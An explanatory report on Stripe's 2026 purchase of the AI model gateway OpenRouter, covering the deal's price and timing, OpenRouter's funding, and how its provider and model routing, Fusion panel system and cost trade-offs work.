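# Stripe's acquisition of OpenRouter

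## What are Stripe and OpenRouter?

Stripe is a payments company. Businesses use its software to charge their customers online. OpenRouter is a much younger and smaller company that gives software developers access to hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) models through one connection. Stripe announced on 19 August 2026 that it would buy OpenRouter, and on 10 November that the purchase was complete. According to Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, Stripe did not disclose the price, but the New York Times put it at $7.5 billion and Axios at more than $8 billion.

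### One request, from an app to a model and back

Suppose a travel agency runs an app that answers customers' questions with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. When a customer asks whether she can move her flight to Friday, the app sends her question over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. The app does this through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The request is a short message to a web address, containing the name of the model, the customer's question, any instructions the agency adds, and an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to charge.

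The provider's software cuts the text into tokens, the units in which AI models read and write text and providers bill for it. A token is often a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model produces its answer token by token, and the provider sends the answer back to the app. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. In *OpenRouter*, a profile of the company for the research firm Contrary Research, Marks (2026) stresses that training, or building the model, is largely a one-time cost, whereas inference costs money with every request.

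Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to SiliconANGLE. If the agency's question and instructions come to 2,000 tokens and the answer to 500, the request costs 1 cent for input and 1.5 cents for output. SiliconANGLE reports that it is not uncommon for a company to use almost a billion tokens a month. A billion tokens would cover 400,000 requests like this one and cost $10,000.

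With one model, the agency needs one account, one bill and one integration, meaning the code that connects its app to an API. But it may want a second model, perhaps so it can use a cheap one for simple questions and an expensive one for complicated itineraries. Each model comes with its own sign-in page, billing and API keys, according to *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invested in OpenRouter. The APIs also differ, and developers need time to learn each one, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenRouter nabs $40M in funding for its AI inference API* (2025). An agency that buys four models from four companies maintains four integrations and reconciles four bills. That number is realistic for heavier users, at least by OpenRouter's account. Its 2025 funding announcement, reproduced in BigDATAwire's *OpenRouter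 Raises $40M to Scale Up Multi-Model Inference for Enterprise* (2025), describes companies whose inference bills often come from four or more models.

Open-weight models add a choice of provider. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so any provider can run it. Several providers may sell the same model at different prices and speeds. One of the writers of the Menlo Ventures post recalls assuming that a popular open model such as Kimi K2 would be equally good from every provider, then finding that it was not.

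OpenRouter's product is a gateway, a service that gives access to many models and providers through one API, one account and one bill. In its announcement of the deal, Stripe counted more than 400 models from more than 80 providers. With a gateway, the travel agency's request takes a slightly longer route:

1. The app sends the question to OpenRouter's web address, with an OpenRouter key and the name of the model it wants.
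2. OpenRouter passes the request to a provider that runs this model.
3. The provider runs the model and returns the answer to OpenRouter, which returns it to the app.
4. OpenRouter works out the cost and subtracts it from the agency's credits, which OpenRouter describes in its documentation as simply deposits to spend on inference.

One prepaid balance covers every model and provider, according to Real Python's reference entry *OpenRouter*. To change models, the developer changes the model's name in a single line of code. Moving an app to OpenRouter is nearly as easy if it already uses OpenAI's standard software kit, because the developer replaces only the web address and the key, according to OpenRouter's *Developer Platform* page. A sample request on the same page lists three models in order, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the second and third as backups. Sending a request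 to a backup provider or model when the first one fails is called failover, and without a gateway the agency's own programmers would have to build it.

The gateway removes the administrative work of using several models, but developers still need to check whether a new model answers travel questions well, and the gateway places one more company between the app and the model. OpenRouter passes on the providers' prices without a markup but charges a fee when customers buy credits. A developer who is content with one model from one provider has little reason to pay it. The business therefore depends on developers wanting many models, which was far from obvious in 2022, when Alex Atallah began to think about the question.

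### How OpenRouter began

Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, had already built one marketplace. In 2017 he and Devin Finzer founded OpenSea, a site for trading NFTs (non-fungible tokens), which are blockchain records that certify ownership of a digital item such as a picture. They are unrelated to the tokens of language models. OpenSea rose and fell with the NFT craze. By Marks's figures, its monthly trading volume fell about 95%, from a peak of $5 billion in January 2022 to $255 million that November. Atallah left during this decline, in July 2022 according to Bloomberg's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026), or in August according to Marks.

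ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Atallah has since recalled wondering whether the market for such models would be winner-take-all. By his account, everybody seemed to assume it would, because OpenAI was so far ahead. If they were right, developers would all go straight to the winner and a gateway would have no purpose.

According to Marks, two events in early 2023 changed Atallah's mind. In February, Meta released LLaMA, an open model that was smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3 but, by Atallah's account, beat it on most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. LLaMA was hard to run, and people struggled to find a use for it. In March, Stanford researchers trained it further on text GPT-3 had produced to make a new model, Alpaca, for under $600. Atallah saw that a small model could learn both style and knowledge from a large one, and that a custom model no longer required a large budget.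 He concluded that there would be hundreds of thousands of models, and that developers would need somewhere to find them and learn what each was good at. NFT traders had faced a similarly scattered market before OpenSea.

His first attempt, in April 2023, was Window.ai, a free Chrome extension that let users plug a model of their choice into any web app that supported it. He built it with the programming framework Plasmo and got to know Plasmo's founder, Louis Vichy. The two started OpenRouter together. Marks dates the founding to May 2023, while OpenRouter's statement on the sale gives early 2023. Accounts also differ on the number of founders. Marks names only Atallah and Vichy, as does *AI Inference at Scale* (2025) by Orrick, the law firm that represented the company in its first funding rounds. *Leading OpenRouter's Series B* (2026), by Alphabet's investment fund CapitalG, counts Chris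 Clark, the chief operating officer, as a third.

Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led OpenRouter's first funding round, recalls in *OpenRouter & Stripe* (2026) that OpenRouter's initial selling point was pooling small customers' purchases to get them better deals from providers. He concedes that it was not necessarily obvious at the time that this would make a durable business.

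OpenRouter states its founding belief as "No single model will win every task". This belief combines two claims. The first is that different models will be best at different tasks, which could prove false if one laboratory pulled ahead in everything. The second is that cheaper models will be good enough for much of the work. This assumes less about the future, because it could hold even if one laboratory did pull ahead, as long as the best model stayed expensive. CapitalG gave both claims as reasons for investing, and estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading ones by roughly three to six months at a fraction of the cost. As an investor, CapitalG had a financial interest in both claims being true.

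### The funding rounds

OpenRouter raised about $153 million from investors before the sale, nearly three quarters of it in the last round.

| Round | Completed | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February 2025 | 25 June 2025 | $12.5 million | Andreessen Horowitz | None reported |
| Series A | April 2025 | 25 June 2025 | $28 million | Menlo Ventures | About $500 million |
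| Series B | February 2026 | 26 May 2026 | $113 million | CapitalG | $1.3 billion |

Help Net Security's *OpenRouter raises $40 million to simplify AI model overload* gives the breakdown of the first two rounds and attributes the $500 million valuation to a person familiar with the matter. OpenRouter (2025) had announced the two rounds as a single sum of $40 million and named the venture capital firm Sequoia as another participant. A valuation here is the value of the whole company implied by the price of the newly sold shares.

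Sources differ on when OpenRouter raised its Series B, which affects any comparison between the $1.3 billion valuation and the price Stripe paid. OpenRouter announced the round on 26 May 2026. Its press release gave no valuation and listed the venture arms of NVIDIA, ServiceNow, MongoDB, Snowflake and Databricks among the new investors. Menlo Ventures, which took part, published the $1.3 billion figure the same day and mentioned in passing that the round "was done in February". Marks nonetheless compares the sale price with a valuation from "just three months earlier", and CapitalG also puts the round three months before the sale.

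Menlo Ventures took part in the round and had no evident reason to make the valuation look older than it was, so its date deserves more weight than one counted from the press release. Whether "done" means that the investors had agreed terms or that they had paid, the price was fixed by February. The valuation was about six months old when Stripe announced the deal, and OpenRouter had grown quickly since. Menlo Ventures reported that revenue doubled between the round and late May, and the staff grew from about 50 in May, by its count, to the 90 that OpenRouter gave in August.

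### Stripe

Stripe, the buyer, is a much larger company than OpenRouter. The brothers Patrick and John Collison founded it in 2010, and it has headquarters in San Francisco and Dublin. Its basic service is handling payments for merchants. A shop that sells shoes online, for example, has to collect the customer's card details safely, ask the customer's bank to approve the charge, and get the money into its own account. It may also want to accept other payment methods in other countries. Stripe handles all of this through an API that the shop's programmers build into the checkout page. Stripe also sells related services, including billing, tax compliance and fraud detection, according to *OpenRouter to Sell to Stripe* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented OpenRouter in the sale.

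Businesses that use Stripe generated $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to figures Stripe published on 24 February 2026. Stripe keeps only a small part of this money as revenue. Stripe says the total is equivalent to roughly 1.6% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP), but it is not a share of GDP, because GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, while payment volume counts the full price of every sale. More than 5 million businesses use Stripe directly or through other platforms, including, according to Stripe, all of the top AI companies.

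Stripe is privately owned, so its shares do not trade on a stock exchange and it does not have to publish the accounts required of a listed company. The Collisons wrote in their annual letter that it "remained robustly profitable" in 2025, without giving a profit figure. The best available measure of Stripe's value is a February 2026 tender offer, in which investors offered to buy shares from current and former employees. The offer valued Stripe at $159 billion, so the $7.5 billion that the New York Times reported for OpenRouter would be a little under 5% of Stripe's value.

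Two investors that praised the acquisition had stakes in both companies. CapitalG's portfolio includes Stripe and OpenRouter, and Andreessen Horowitz backed OpenRouter from its seed round and helped fund Stripe's tender offer.

OpenRouter writes that for years before the deal, people had called it "Stripe for LLMs" (large language models), since each company offers one API that connects to many suppliers. These are banks and card networks for Stripe, and model providers for OpenRouter. OpenRouter, which sells credits to developers around the world, was also already a Stripe customer. Stripe had publicly presented it as one on 29 January 2026, almost seven months before the sale.

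## What did Stripe agree to, what did it pay, and when did the deal close?

On 23 July 2026, almost four weeks before the official announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter. The companies' announcements gave no price, so every published figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. The highest figure is about $3 billion above the lowest.

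### From talks to an agreement

The Currency's *Stripe in talks to buy buzzy AI model marketplace OpenRouter* carries the opening of the Journal's report, which is more cautious than most retellings. The Journal's sources thought a deal could come soon, but that the talks could also collapse or another buyer could step in. Several other big technology companies had also been considering deals. The Journal had not learned the price under discussion, but some of its sources said OpenRouter could fetch about $10 billion in a sale.

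This was an estimate of what a buyer might pay, but a day later Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) and Dina's *Stripe in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10bn* (2026) both described talks at around that price. By August, SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) reported that the talks had opened "nearer to $10 billion", which would mean Stripe bargained the price down by $2 billion or more. That may have happened, but the Journal's wording does not establish it. People on the selling side also had a reason to mention a high number while other buyers were still interested.

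Sun and colleagues reported for Bloomberg on Sunday 16 August that Stripe had finalized an agreement to pay more than $7 billion for OpenRouter, and that the final price could still change. A Stripe spokesperson told them the company does not comment on rumors or speculation, and OpenRouter declined to comment.

The two companies published separate announcements the following Wednesday, 19 August. Stripe wrote that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter but did not give the price, form of payment or expected closing date. OpenRouter's founders added that the sale was subject to "customary closing conditions" and that they expected it to close "in the coming weeks". The Stack's *Stripe acquires OpenRouter, setting up a battle for AI routing business* called it Stripe's largest acquisition ever. According to SiliconANGLE, Stripe agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.1 billion for Bridge, which makes software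 for payments in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar). The lowest figure reported for OpenRouter is more than six times that price.

### How much did Stripe pay?

The New York Times and Axios also reported on the price on the day of the announcement. The Axios article, *Scoop*, was about a letter that Stripe had sent to its investors. Payments Dive, a trade publication, and The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more* both describe the Times' sourcing.

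| Outlet | Date (2026) | Reported price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 23 July | About $10 billion | Some of several people familiar with the talks, on what a sale could fetch |
| Bloomberg | 16 August | More than $7 billion | People familiar with the matter, before the announcement |
| New York Times | 19 August | $7.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for the founders and $6 billion for investors | One person with knowledge of the agreement |
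| Axios | 19 August | More than $8 billion, mostly in stock | Axios's own unnamed sources |

The Journal's figure predates the agreement, so it is poor evidence of the final price. Bloomberg's figure is a minimum and is consistent with both later figures. The only real disagreement is between the Times and Axios, whose figures differ by at least half a billion dollars. A Stripe spokesperson declined to discuss financial terms with Payments Dive, and Axios reported that even Stripe's letter to its own investors omitted the price.

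Payment in stock could explain the gap, although neither outlet offers this explanation. Stripe isn't publicly traded, so its shares have no daily market price. The most recent public benchmark in August was the $159 billion valuation from February's tender offer, up from $91.5 billion a year earlier. Someone who valued the shares at the February price could get a different total from someone who used a newer estimate.

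As a hypothetical example, if Stripe agreed to pay $2 billion in cash plus shares worth $5.5 billion at the February price, the total would be $7.5 billion, the Times's figure. If Stripe's shares had gained 10% by August, they would be worth $6.05 billion and the total would be $8.05 billion, which matches Axios's "more than $8 billion". A 10% gain is plausible because Stripe told investors that its share price had compounded at 31% since its Series D, an early funding round. If that is an annual rate, as it appears to be, it implies growth of about 14% in half a year.

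The figures may also differ because one source counted payments to keep employees at the company and the other didn't, or because one source was wrong. The Times had a single source for its total, and Axios did not say how many it had. Together, the reports support a price above $7 billion, probably between $7.5 billion and a little over $8 billion, compared with a valuation of $1.3 billion in OpenRouter's last funding round.

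The Times's split of the money, a fifth to the founders and four fifths to investors, is harder to accept than its total. At the reported valuations, investors in OpenRouter's last two rounds bought only about 14% of the company: a little under 9% for $113 million in the Series B, and about 5%, after later dilution, for $28 million in the Series A. For investors to own 80%, those in the seed round would have had to get roughly three quarters of the company for $12.5 million, much more than seed investors normally take. The split also leaves nothing for OpenRouter's 90 or so employees, although startups usually pay their staff partly in shares or options.

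The Times's source may have used "investors" to mean every shareholder except the founders, but including employees would probably explain only part of the gap. The founders may have sold some of their shares to investors before the deal. Or the $1.5 billion may be a payment on top of what the founders received for their shares, perhaps conditional on their staying at Stripe. No public source settles this, so the $1.5 billion is not a reliable guide to the founders' stake in OpenRouter.

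### What payment in stock means

If Axios is right that most of the price was in stock, OpenRouter's owners exchanged much of their holding in one private company for a holding in another. The Next Web's description of OpenRouter's backers as "cashing out" would then apply only to the smaller, cash part. To sell their Stripe shares, the former owners would normally have to wait for Stripe to arrange a sale, as it did in February, or to go public. Stripe may not go public for a long time. It told investors in the August letter that being privately held suited the present moment best, and Axios concluded that any listing was on indefinite hold. CapitalG and Andreessen Horowitz already had stakes in Stripe, which the stock would have enlarged.

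Paying mostly in stock saved Stripe cash but gave away part of the company. On Axios's figure, "mostly in stock" implies more than $4 billion in shares, and $4 billion would be about 2.5% of Stripe at its February valuation. Stripe may have wanted to keep cash for PayPal, which it was pursuing at the time with the investment firm Advent International in a bid that press reports put at $53 billion, but this is a guess.

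In the same letter, Stripe told investors that staying private let it pay for acquisitions without reducing each existing shareholder's percentage of the company. It said it had fewer shares than three years earlier, even after significant acquisitions. That count could not include any shares issued to complete the OpenRouter purchase, which closed almost three months later. Stripe could offset such shares by buying back others, but it would need cash to do so.

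### What the companies promised and what they kept private

At signing, OpenRouter promised users that its mission, name, product and roadmap would stay the same. It said developers would not have to change their integrations and its "current commitments" to customers would stand. It also promised that its routing would remain neutral under a parent company. The travel agency with the flight-change app could therefore expect its key, credits and code to work as before.

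The promises have no end date, which makes them broad and hard to enforce. They appear in a blog post signed by the three founders, and nothing public shows that the sale agreement binds Stripe to them. A change to the roadmap would also be harder to notice than a change of name, because outsiders rarely know everything on a roadmap.

The founders wrote that they were excited to grow the team and wanted to keep the speed and efficiency of a 90-person startup. A Stripe spokesperson declined to tell Payments Dive whether the company expected job cuts.

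Several terms that would help an outsider judge the deal remain private:

- the exact price, and how much of it was cash
- the value the agreement placed on each Stripe share, and whether the number of shares was fixed
- how long the founders and employees must stay to receive all of their money

The last of these matters a great deal because much of what Stripe bought is the future work of about 90 people. Buyers commonly hold back part of the payment, or grant new shares that employees earn over several years, so that people do not leave as soon as the sale closes. Cleary Gottlieb, OpenRouter's law firm, named five lawyers advising on executive compensation and employee benefits but did not describe the arrangements. A publicly traded buyer would normally have had to publish at least the main terms if the purchase was material to its business.

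### Why did closing take 83 days?

The buyer and seller remain separate companies after they sign an acquisition agreement. The sale takes effect at closing, once they have met the conditions in the contract. These usually include approval by the seller's shareholders and any required regulatory clearance.

On 10 November 2026, US time, Stripe announced from San Francisco and Dublin that it had completed the acquisition, according to Stripe Japan's press release of 16 November, *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026) ("Stripe completes acquisition of OpenRouter"). The legal closing could have come slightly earlier. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026) gives the same date, but it links to the press release as its source, so it does not confirm the date independently.

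The 83 days from 19 August to 10 November are a long time for a deal expected to close "in the coming weeks", but not for a Stripe acquisition. By SiliconANGLE's dates, the Bridge purchase took about four months, from October 2024 to February 2025. Stripe's purchase of Metronome, which makes software for usage-based billing (charging customers for what they use instead of a fixed subscription), took only from December to January.

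A regulatory waiting period probably accounts for some of the 83 days. In the US, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning certain mergers to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait before closing (Federal Register, 2026). OpenRouter's reported price is many times the Act's size threshold, so Stripe almost certainly had to file unless an exemption applied.

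The standard wait is 30 days from the filing, during which the two agencies look for signs that the merger would harm competition. They can end the wait early if they see no problem. If they want to investigate further, they issue a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies can't close until they have complied and a further period, usually 30 days, has passed. A buyer can also withdraw its filing and submit it again, which gives the agencies another 30 days without a second request. *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2026), a guide for the author's law students at Georgetown, notes that almost all challenges to mergers result from these reviews, while challenges by states and private parties are rare.

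An ordinary review could fill most of the 83 days. The review period starts when the companies file, which is often a few weeks after signing. If Stripe filed in early September, the first 30 days would have ended in early October, and withdrawing and resubmitting the filing would have extended the wait to early November. A full second-request investigation is less likely, because these usually last many months. This timeline is inferred only from the general rules. Regulators in other countries may also have had to approve the sale, or the companies may have needed the time for other work, such as arranging to issue Stripe shares to OpenRouter's owners.

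No public explanation for the timing has come to light, and Stripe Japan's release gave no reason for it. Cleary Gottlieb mentioned three antitrust lawyers on its team, but this explains little because any deal of this size calls for antitrust advice. Even if the agencies announced nothing, they could have taken a closer look. According to Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement*, agency press releases covered only a third of the publicly disclosed second-request investigations that ended in the third quarter of 2025. The deals not covered by press releases all closed, presumably with unconditional approval.

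The wait may also have changed the price. If the agreement fixed the number of Stripe shares that OpenRouter's owners would receive, the value of the payment changed with Stripe's value until closing, whereas a fixed dollar amount would have meant adjusting the number of shares. Stripe Japan gave no price in November, so the reported figures describe what Stripe agreed to pay in August, and what it paid at closing could have been worth more or less.

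## How does OpenRouter choose where a request goes, and does routing cut costs?

OpenRouter routes requests in two ways. Provider routing picks the company that will run the customer's chosen model. Model routing picks the model itself, and OpenRouter does this only for customers who ask for it. Those requests then go through provider routing like any other.

Routing a request to a cheaper provider of the same model saves money, usually with little loss of quality, because the providers sell roughly the same product. Routing it to a cheaper model also saves money, but that model is a different product and may give a worse answer.

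### Choosing a provider

In mid-October 2026, OpenRouter still documented a default rule that customers could work out by hand:

1. Move providers that have had significant outages in the last 30 seconds to the back of the line.
2. Look at the cheapest of the stable providers and pick one at random, with chances proportional to 1/price².
3. Keep the other providers for failover.

Suppose three providers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens for the same model. If all three are stable, their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the $1 provider about 73% of requests, the $2 provider 18% and the $3 provider 8%. The average price is about $1.35 per million tokens.

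If the chances were proportional to 1/price instead, the shares would be 55%, 27% and 18%, and the average price would rise to $1.64. Always using the cheapest provider would lower it to $1, but that provider might not have the capacity for everyone's requests. OpenRouter says it spreads requests across providers for uptime.

Suppose the $2 provider has just had an outage. Only the weights 1 and 1/9 remain, so the $1 provider gets 90% of first attempts and the $3 provider gets 10%. If the $1 provider fails, OpenRouter tries the $3 provider next and the $2 provider last.

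This rule used list prices, but caching can make the actual price lower. A provider can store its processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when the same text arrives again. Suppose a provider lists input at $2 per million tokens and charges a tenth of that for cached text. If 80% of the input comes from its cache, the average price is 56 cents per million tokens. The old rule would still have ranked this provider behind one that charged $1 and cached nothing.

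By late November OpenRouter had replaced the rule with a new default that compares "what a good response would actually cost" at each provider. It uses recent traffic to measure the price after caching, the speed of the answer, the delay before it starts, and how often the provider fails or rejects requests. OpenRouter also checks whether a provider's tool calls are well formed. A tool call is a model's request to use other software, such as the travel agency's booking system.

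OpenRouter sends most of the traffic to providers close to the best, picking among them at random. It sends a small share to those far behind so that it notices if they improve. A provider with far more errors than the others gets no traffic until it recovers. Follow-up requests in a conversation stay with the same provider as long as it has the earlier text cached.

The new default should track customers' real costs better, but it is harder to check. Anyone with a price list could calculate each provider's share of requests under the old default. OpenRouter's description of the new one gives no comparable formula, and the new default uses OpenRouter's own measurements, which matters for whether the company can stay neutral.

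### How providers of the same model differ

A provider can save memory and make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means storing its parameters with less numerical precision, for example in 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16. The quantized model may answer some prompts worse. OpenRouter acknowledges in a routing guide that some providers' heavily quantized versions perform worse than the same model from other providers. Under the old rule, a provider that saved money this way and cut its price gained traffic. The new default would detect a drop in quality only if it affected tool calls.

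OpenRouter tests tool calls with a benchmark that closely resembles the travel agency's app. In τ²-Bench Airline, a model has to follow a policy manual, talk to a simulated customer and use tools to search flights, change bookings and issue refunds. According to its *τ²-Bench* page, OpenRouter runs the test continuously on the same provider connections that serve customers. It chose a test on which even weak models do fairly well, so that the scores would reveal differences between providers. OpenRouter uses the results to route requests that involve tools.

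Customers who don't want the default can override it:

| What the customer can set | What OpenRouter then does |
|---|---|
| An order of providers | Tries them in that order, then others unless the customer turns failover off |
| Lowest price | Tries the cheapest provider first |
| Highest speed | Tries the provider that produces the most tokens per second first, or the one that responds soonest |
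| A maximum price | Rejects the request if no provider is cheap enough |
| A data policy | Excludes providers that collect user data, or those that retain prompts |
| Numerical precision | Uses only providers that run the model at the chosen precision |

A provider that misses a speed target moves to the end of the list but, unlike one that exceeds the price limit, stays available. The data setting matters to businesses because, by default, requests may go to providers that store user data and train on it. Excluding providers, however, leaves OpenRouter with fewer backups.

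### What failover covers

If a provider returns a server error or is out of capacity, OpenRouter tries another provider of the same model. If they all fail, it moves on to any backup models listed in the request. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* documentation, any error can trigger the switch by default, including a prompt that is too long for the model or a block by its content filter. The customer pays the price of the model that answers, and OpenRouter doesn't charge for failed attempts.

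Failover happens only when a request returns an error. If a model wrongly tells a traveler that her ticket is refundable, OpenRouter receives a normal response and doesn't try another model.

Routing also can't help when OpenRouter itself fails. In August 2025, a database problem took down the whole service, including its backups, for about 50 minutes, according to OpenRouter's guide. A customer who can't accept that risk needs a direct connection to at least one provider, which brings back some of the work the gateway removed.

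### How a router predicts which model is good enough

A model router has to choose a model before any answers exist, so it can use only the request, the prices and how each model did on earlier requests. The simplest routers use fixed rules, such as sending requests that contain code to a stronger model. Others compare each request with labeled examples and choose the model that did well on the most similar ones.

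A third approach is to train a program to predict how likely each model is to answer correctly. RouteLLM, a 2024 research project, trained its router on people's preferences between pairs of answers. According to *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), early work of this kind mostly involved one small model and one large one, and later researchers extended it to larger groups of models.

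Many routers turn these predictions into a choice by calculating a score for each model:

predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost

The router picks the model with the highest score. If the predictions are accurate, no other rule gets more correct answers on average for the same budget. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to earlier research. The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the customer will give up to save money.

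The travel agency could apply this to two Anthropic models. LiteLLM, which makes gateway software that companies host themselves, lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5 at $5 and $25. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.45 cents on Haiku and 2.25 cents on Opus. If the router predicts a 90% chance of a correct answer from Haiku and 95% from Opus, Opus costs 1.8 cents more for 5 extra percentage points, or 36 cents for each additional correct answer. The router should pick Opus only if a correct answer is worth more than 36 cents to the agency.

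The arithmetic is simple, but the router needs to tell a 90% chance from a 60% one by looking at the question alone.

### OpenRouter's automatic router

OpenRouter's Auto Router has used at least three methods in two years. OpenRouter announced in *Happy New Year! Introducing a new Auto Router* (2025) that it was testing technology from Not Diamond, which specializes in routing. At the time, the router chose among 19 models.

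In August 2026 OpenRouter switched to choosing models based on its customers' spending. A small, fast model sorted each request into one of about 30 types, such as code debugging or customer support. The router looked up which models customers had spent the most on for that type over the previous seven days, then picked one that fit the customer's chosen cost level. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* argues that many independent buyers collectively judge better than a single expert.

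However, spending is an imperfect measure of quality because it also reflects habit and price. Users spend more on an expensive model than on a cheap one for the same number of requests, although sorting models by cost level reduces this problem. The router could also reinforce its own choices, because every request it sends to a model adds to the spending on that model. OpenRouter's announcement does not mention excluding these requests.

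OpenRouter compared the August version of its router with the previous one on five benchmarks. At the default setting, running all five cost $901, against $1,356 for the old router, a saving of 34%. Scores were similar on three tests and much higher on two that involved searching the web, although one of those cost almost twice as much as before. At the highest cost setting, the score on a coding test rose from 30.4% to 60.7%, but the cost rose more than fourfold. The results show that OpenRouter improved its router, but they don't show whether customers should use a router instead of sending every request to one model, because OpenRouter didn't include that option in the comparison.

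By late November OpenRouter had changed the method again. A fast decision model now rates eleven aspects of each request, including its difficulty and whether more thinking would help. The router weighs this rating against current prices, benchmark results and what is already cached, then picks a model and a reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers). OpenRouter charges no extra fee for this, but warns that the new default costs more per task than the previous version. Customers who want to stay near their old costs have to choose the low setting.

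Rating a request adds little delay if OpenRouter's decision model performs like TypeSafe JEV, which LiteLLM tested in September. JEV took a median of 127 milliseconds to classify a request, compared with 688 for Claude Haiku. OpenRouter calls this stage "Jev Router" in its documentation, which suggests that it uses the same technology.

### Fusion

Fusion, which OpenRouter launched in 2026, uses more models per request instead of cheaper ones. It sends a question to a panel of models at once, each with access to web search. A judge model reads all the answers and lists where they agree, where they conflict and what they miss. Another model call then produces the final answer from this analysis.

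Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, published on OpenRouter's website, reports a test on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the AI company Perplexity. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel. A judge model graded each answer three times against about 39 criteria covering accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. The models were current in June 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones.

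| Models | DRACO score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, run twice | 65.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |

The panel of three cheaper models cost half as much as Fable 5 and scored almost the same. This is the best evidence that Fusion can save money, but only for a customer who would otherwise pay for Fable 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro alone beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Adding two more models, a judge and a final call to Opus raised its score by 4.4 points, and the customer pays for each of these additions.

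OpenRouter's results suggest that most of the gain comes from answering twice and merging the answers, although OpenRouter attributes it to the diversity of the models. Pairing Opus with GPT-5.5 raised the score 8.8 points above Opus alone, and pairing Opus with itself raised it 6.7 points, about three quarters as much.

The test has other weaknesses. Fable's content filters blocked 7 of the 100 tasks, so its scores cover only 93. In early runs, the models found DRACO's grading criteria online, and OpenRouter blocked those pages before producing the published results. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) treats the results as a useful signal but stresses that they are OpenRouter's own numbers. vLLM offers a competing panel system that lets its operators decide when a panel is worth paying for.

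Thomas writes that a request often takes two to three times as long with Fusion, and that Fusion does not replace Fable on long tasks, which DRACO does not include. For the travel agency, Fusion might suit a complicated itinerary with visas for six countries, but it would be wasteful for a question about baggage allowance.

### Ori Eval

A developer can also choose one model carefully and use it for everything. OpenRouter's *Ori Eval* is a program that helps with this choice. A developer asks which model is best for, say, a customer support app, and the program then:

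1. searches the app's code for test material, such as existing prompts, chat logs and correct answers
2. asks whether accuracy, speed or cost matters most, if the answer would change the test
3. writes the tests and runs them on models from OpenRouter's catalog that fit the developer's price limit
4. recommends one model and reports the scores, speed and cost.

For the travel agency, a test might give the model a request to move a flight to Friday, then check that the model looked up the booking and did not cancel it. A judge model grades answers that have no single correct wording. The program keeps the rest of the setup fixed so that a change in the score reflects the model. OpenRouter suggests running the tests again when new models appear.

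Testing costs money because every test calls real models, but the agency pays only when it runs a test, and it can see what it gains. The results depend on the test cases. Twenty simple questions could make a cheap model look good enough for an app whose customers often ask hard ones.

### What a routed bill looks like

Factory claims that the model routing it sells saves customers 20% to 25%, and Not Diamond claims about 30% for its own, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Whether a customer saves that much depends on costs that a simple price comparison leaves out.

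Suppose the travel agency sends all 100,000 of its monthly requests to Opus 5. At 2.25 cents each, they cost $2,250. If a router instead sends the 70,000 requests that look easiest to Haiku 4.5, those cost $315 and the other 30,000 cost $675. The total falls by 56%, to $990.

Caching reduces the saving from routing. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens repeat instructions and earlier messages, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. If the agency had stayed with Opus, each request would have cost only 1.575 cents. A router that keeps switching models may lose some or all of this discount, because one model can't use another's cache.

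The router will also make mistakes. Suppose 5% of the requests it sends to Haiku, or 3,500, get a bad answer when Opus would have given a good one. If all of these customers ask again and Opus answers, the repeats cost $79. If one in ten also phones the agency, and each call costs $2 in staff time, the calls add $700.

| Costs included | Opus only | With router | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List prices | $2,250 | $990 | −56% |
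| Lost caching | $1,575 | $990 | −37% |
| Repeated requests | $1,575 | $1,069 | −32% |
| Phone calls | $1,575 | $1,769 | +12% |

Each row adds to the one above it. The assumptions are invented, but they show how mistakes can cost more than cheaper tokens save. An agency would save about a third if its customers never phoned, but if they phoned as often as assumed here, it would pay more than if it had stayed with Opus.

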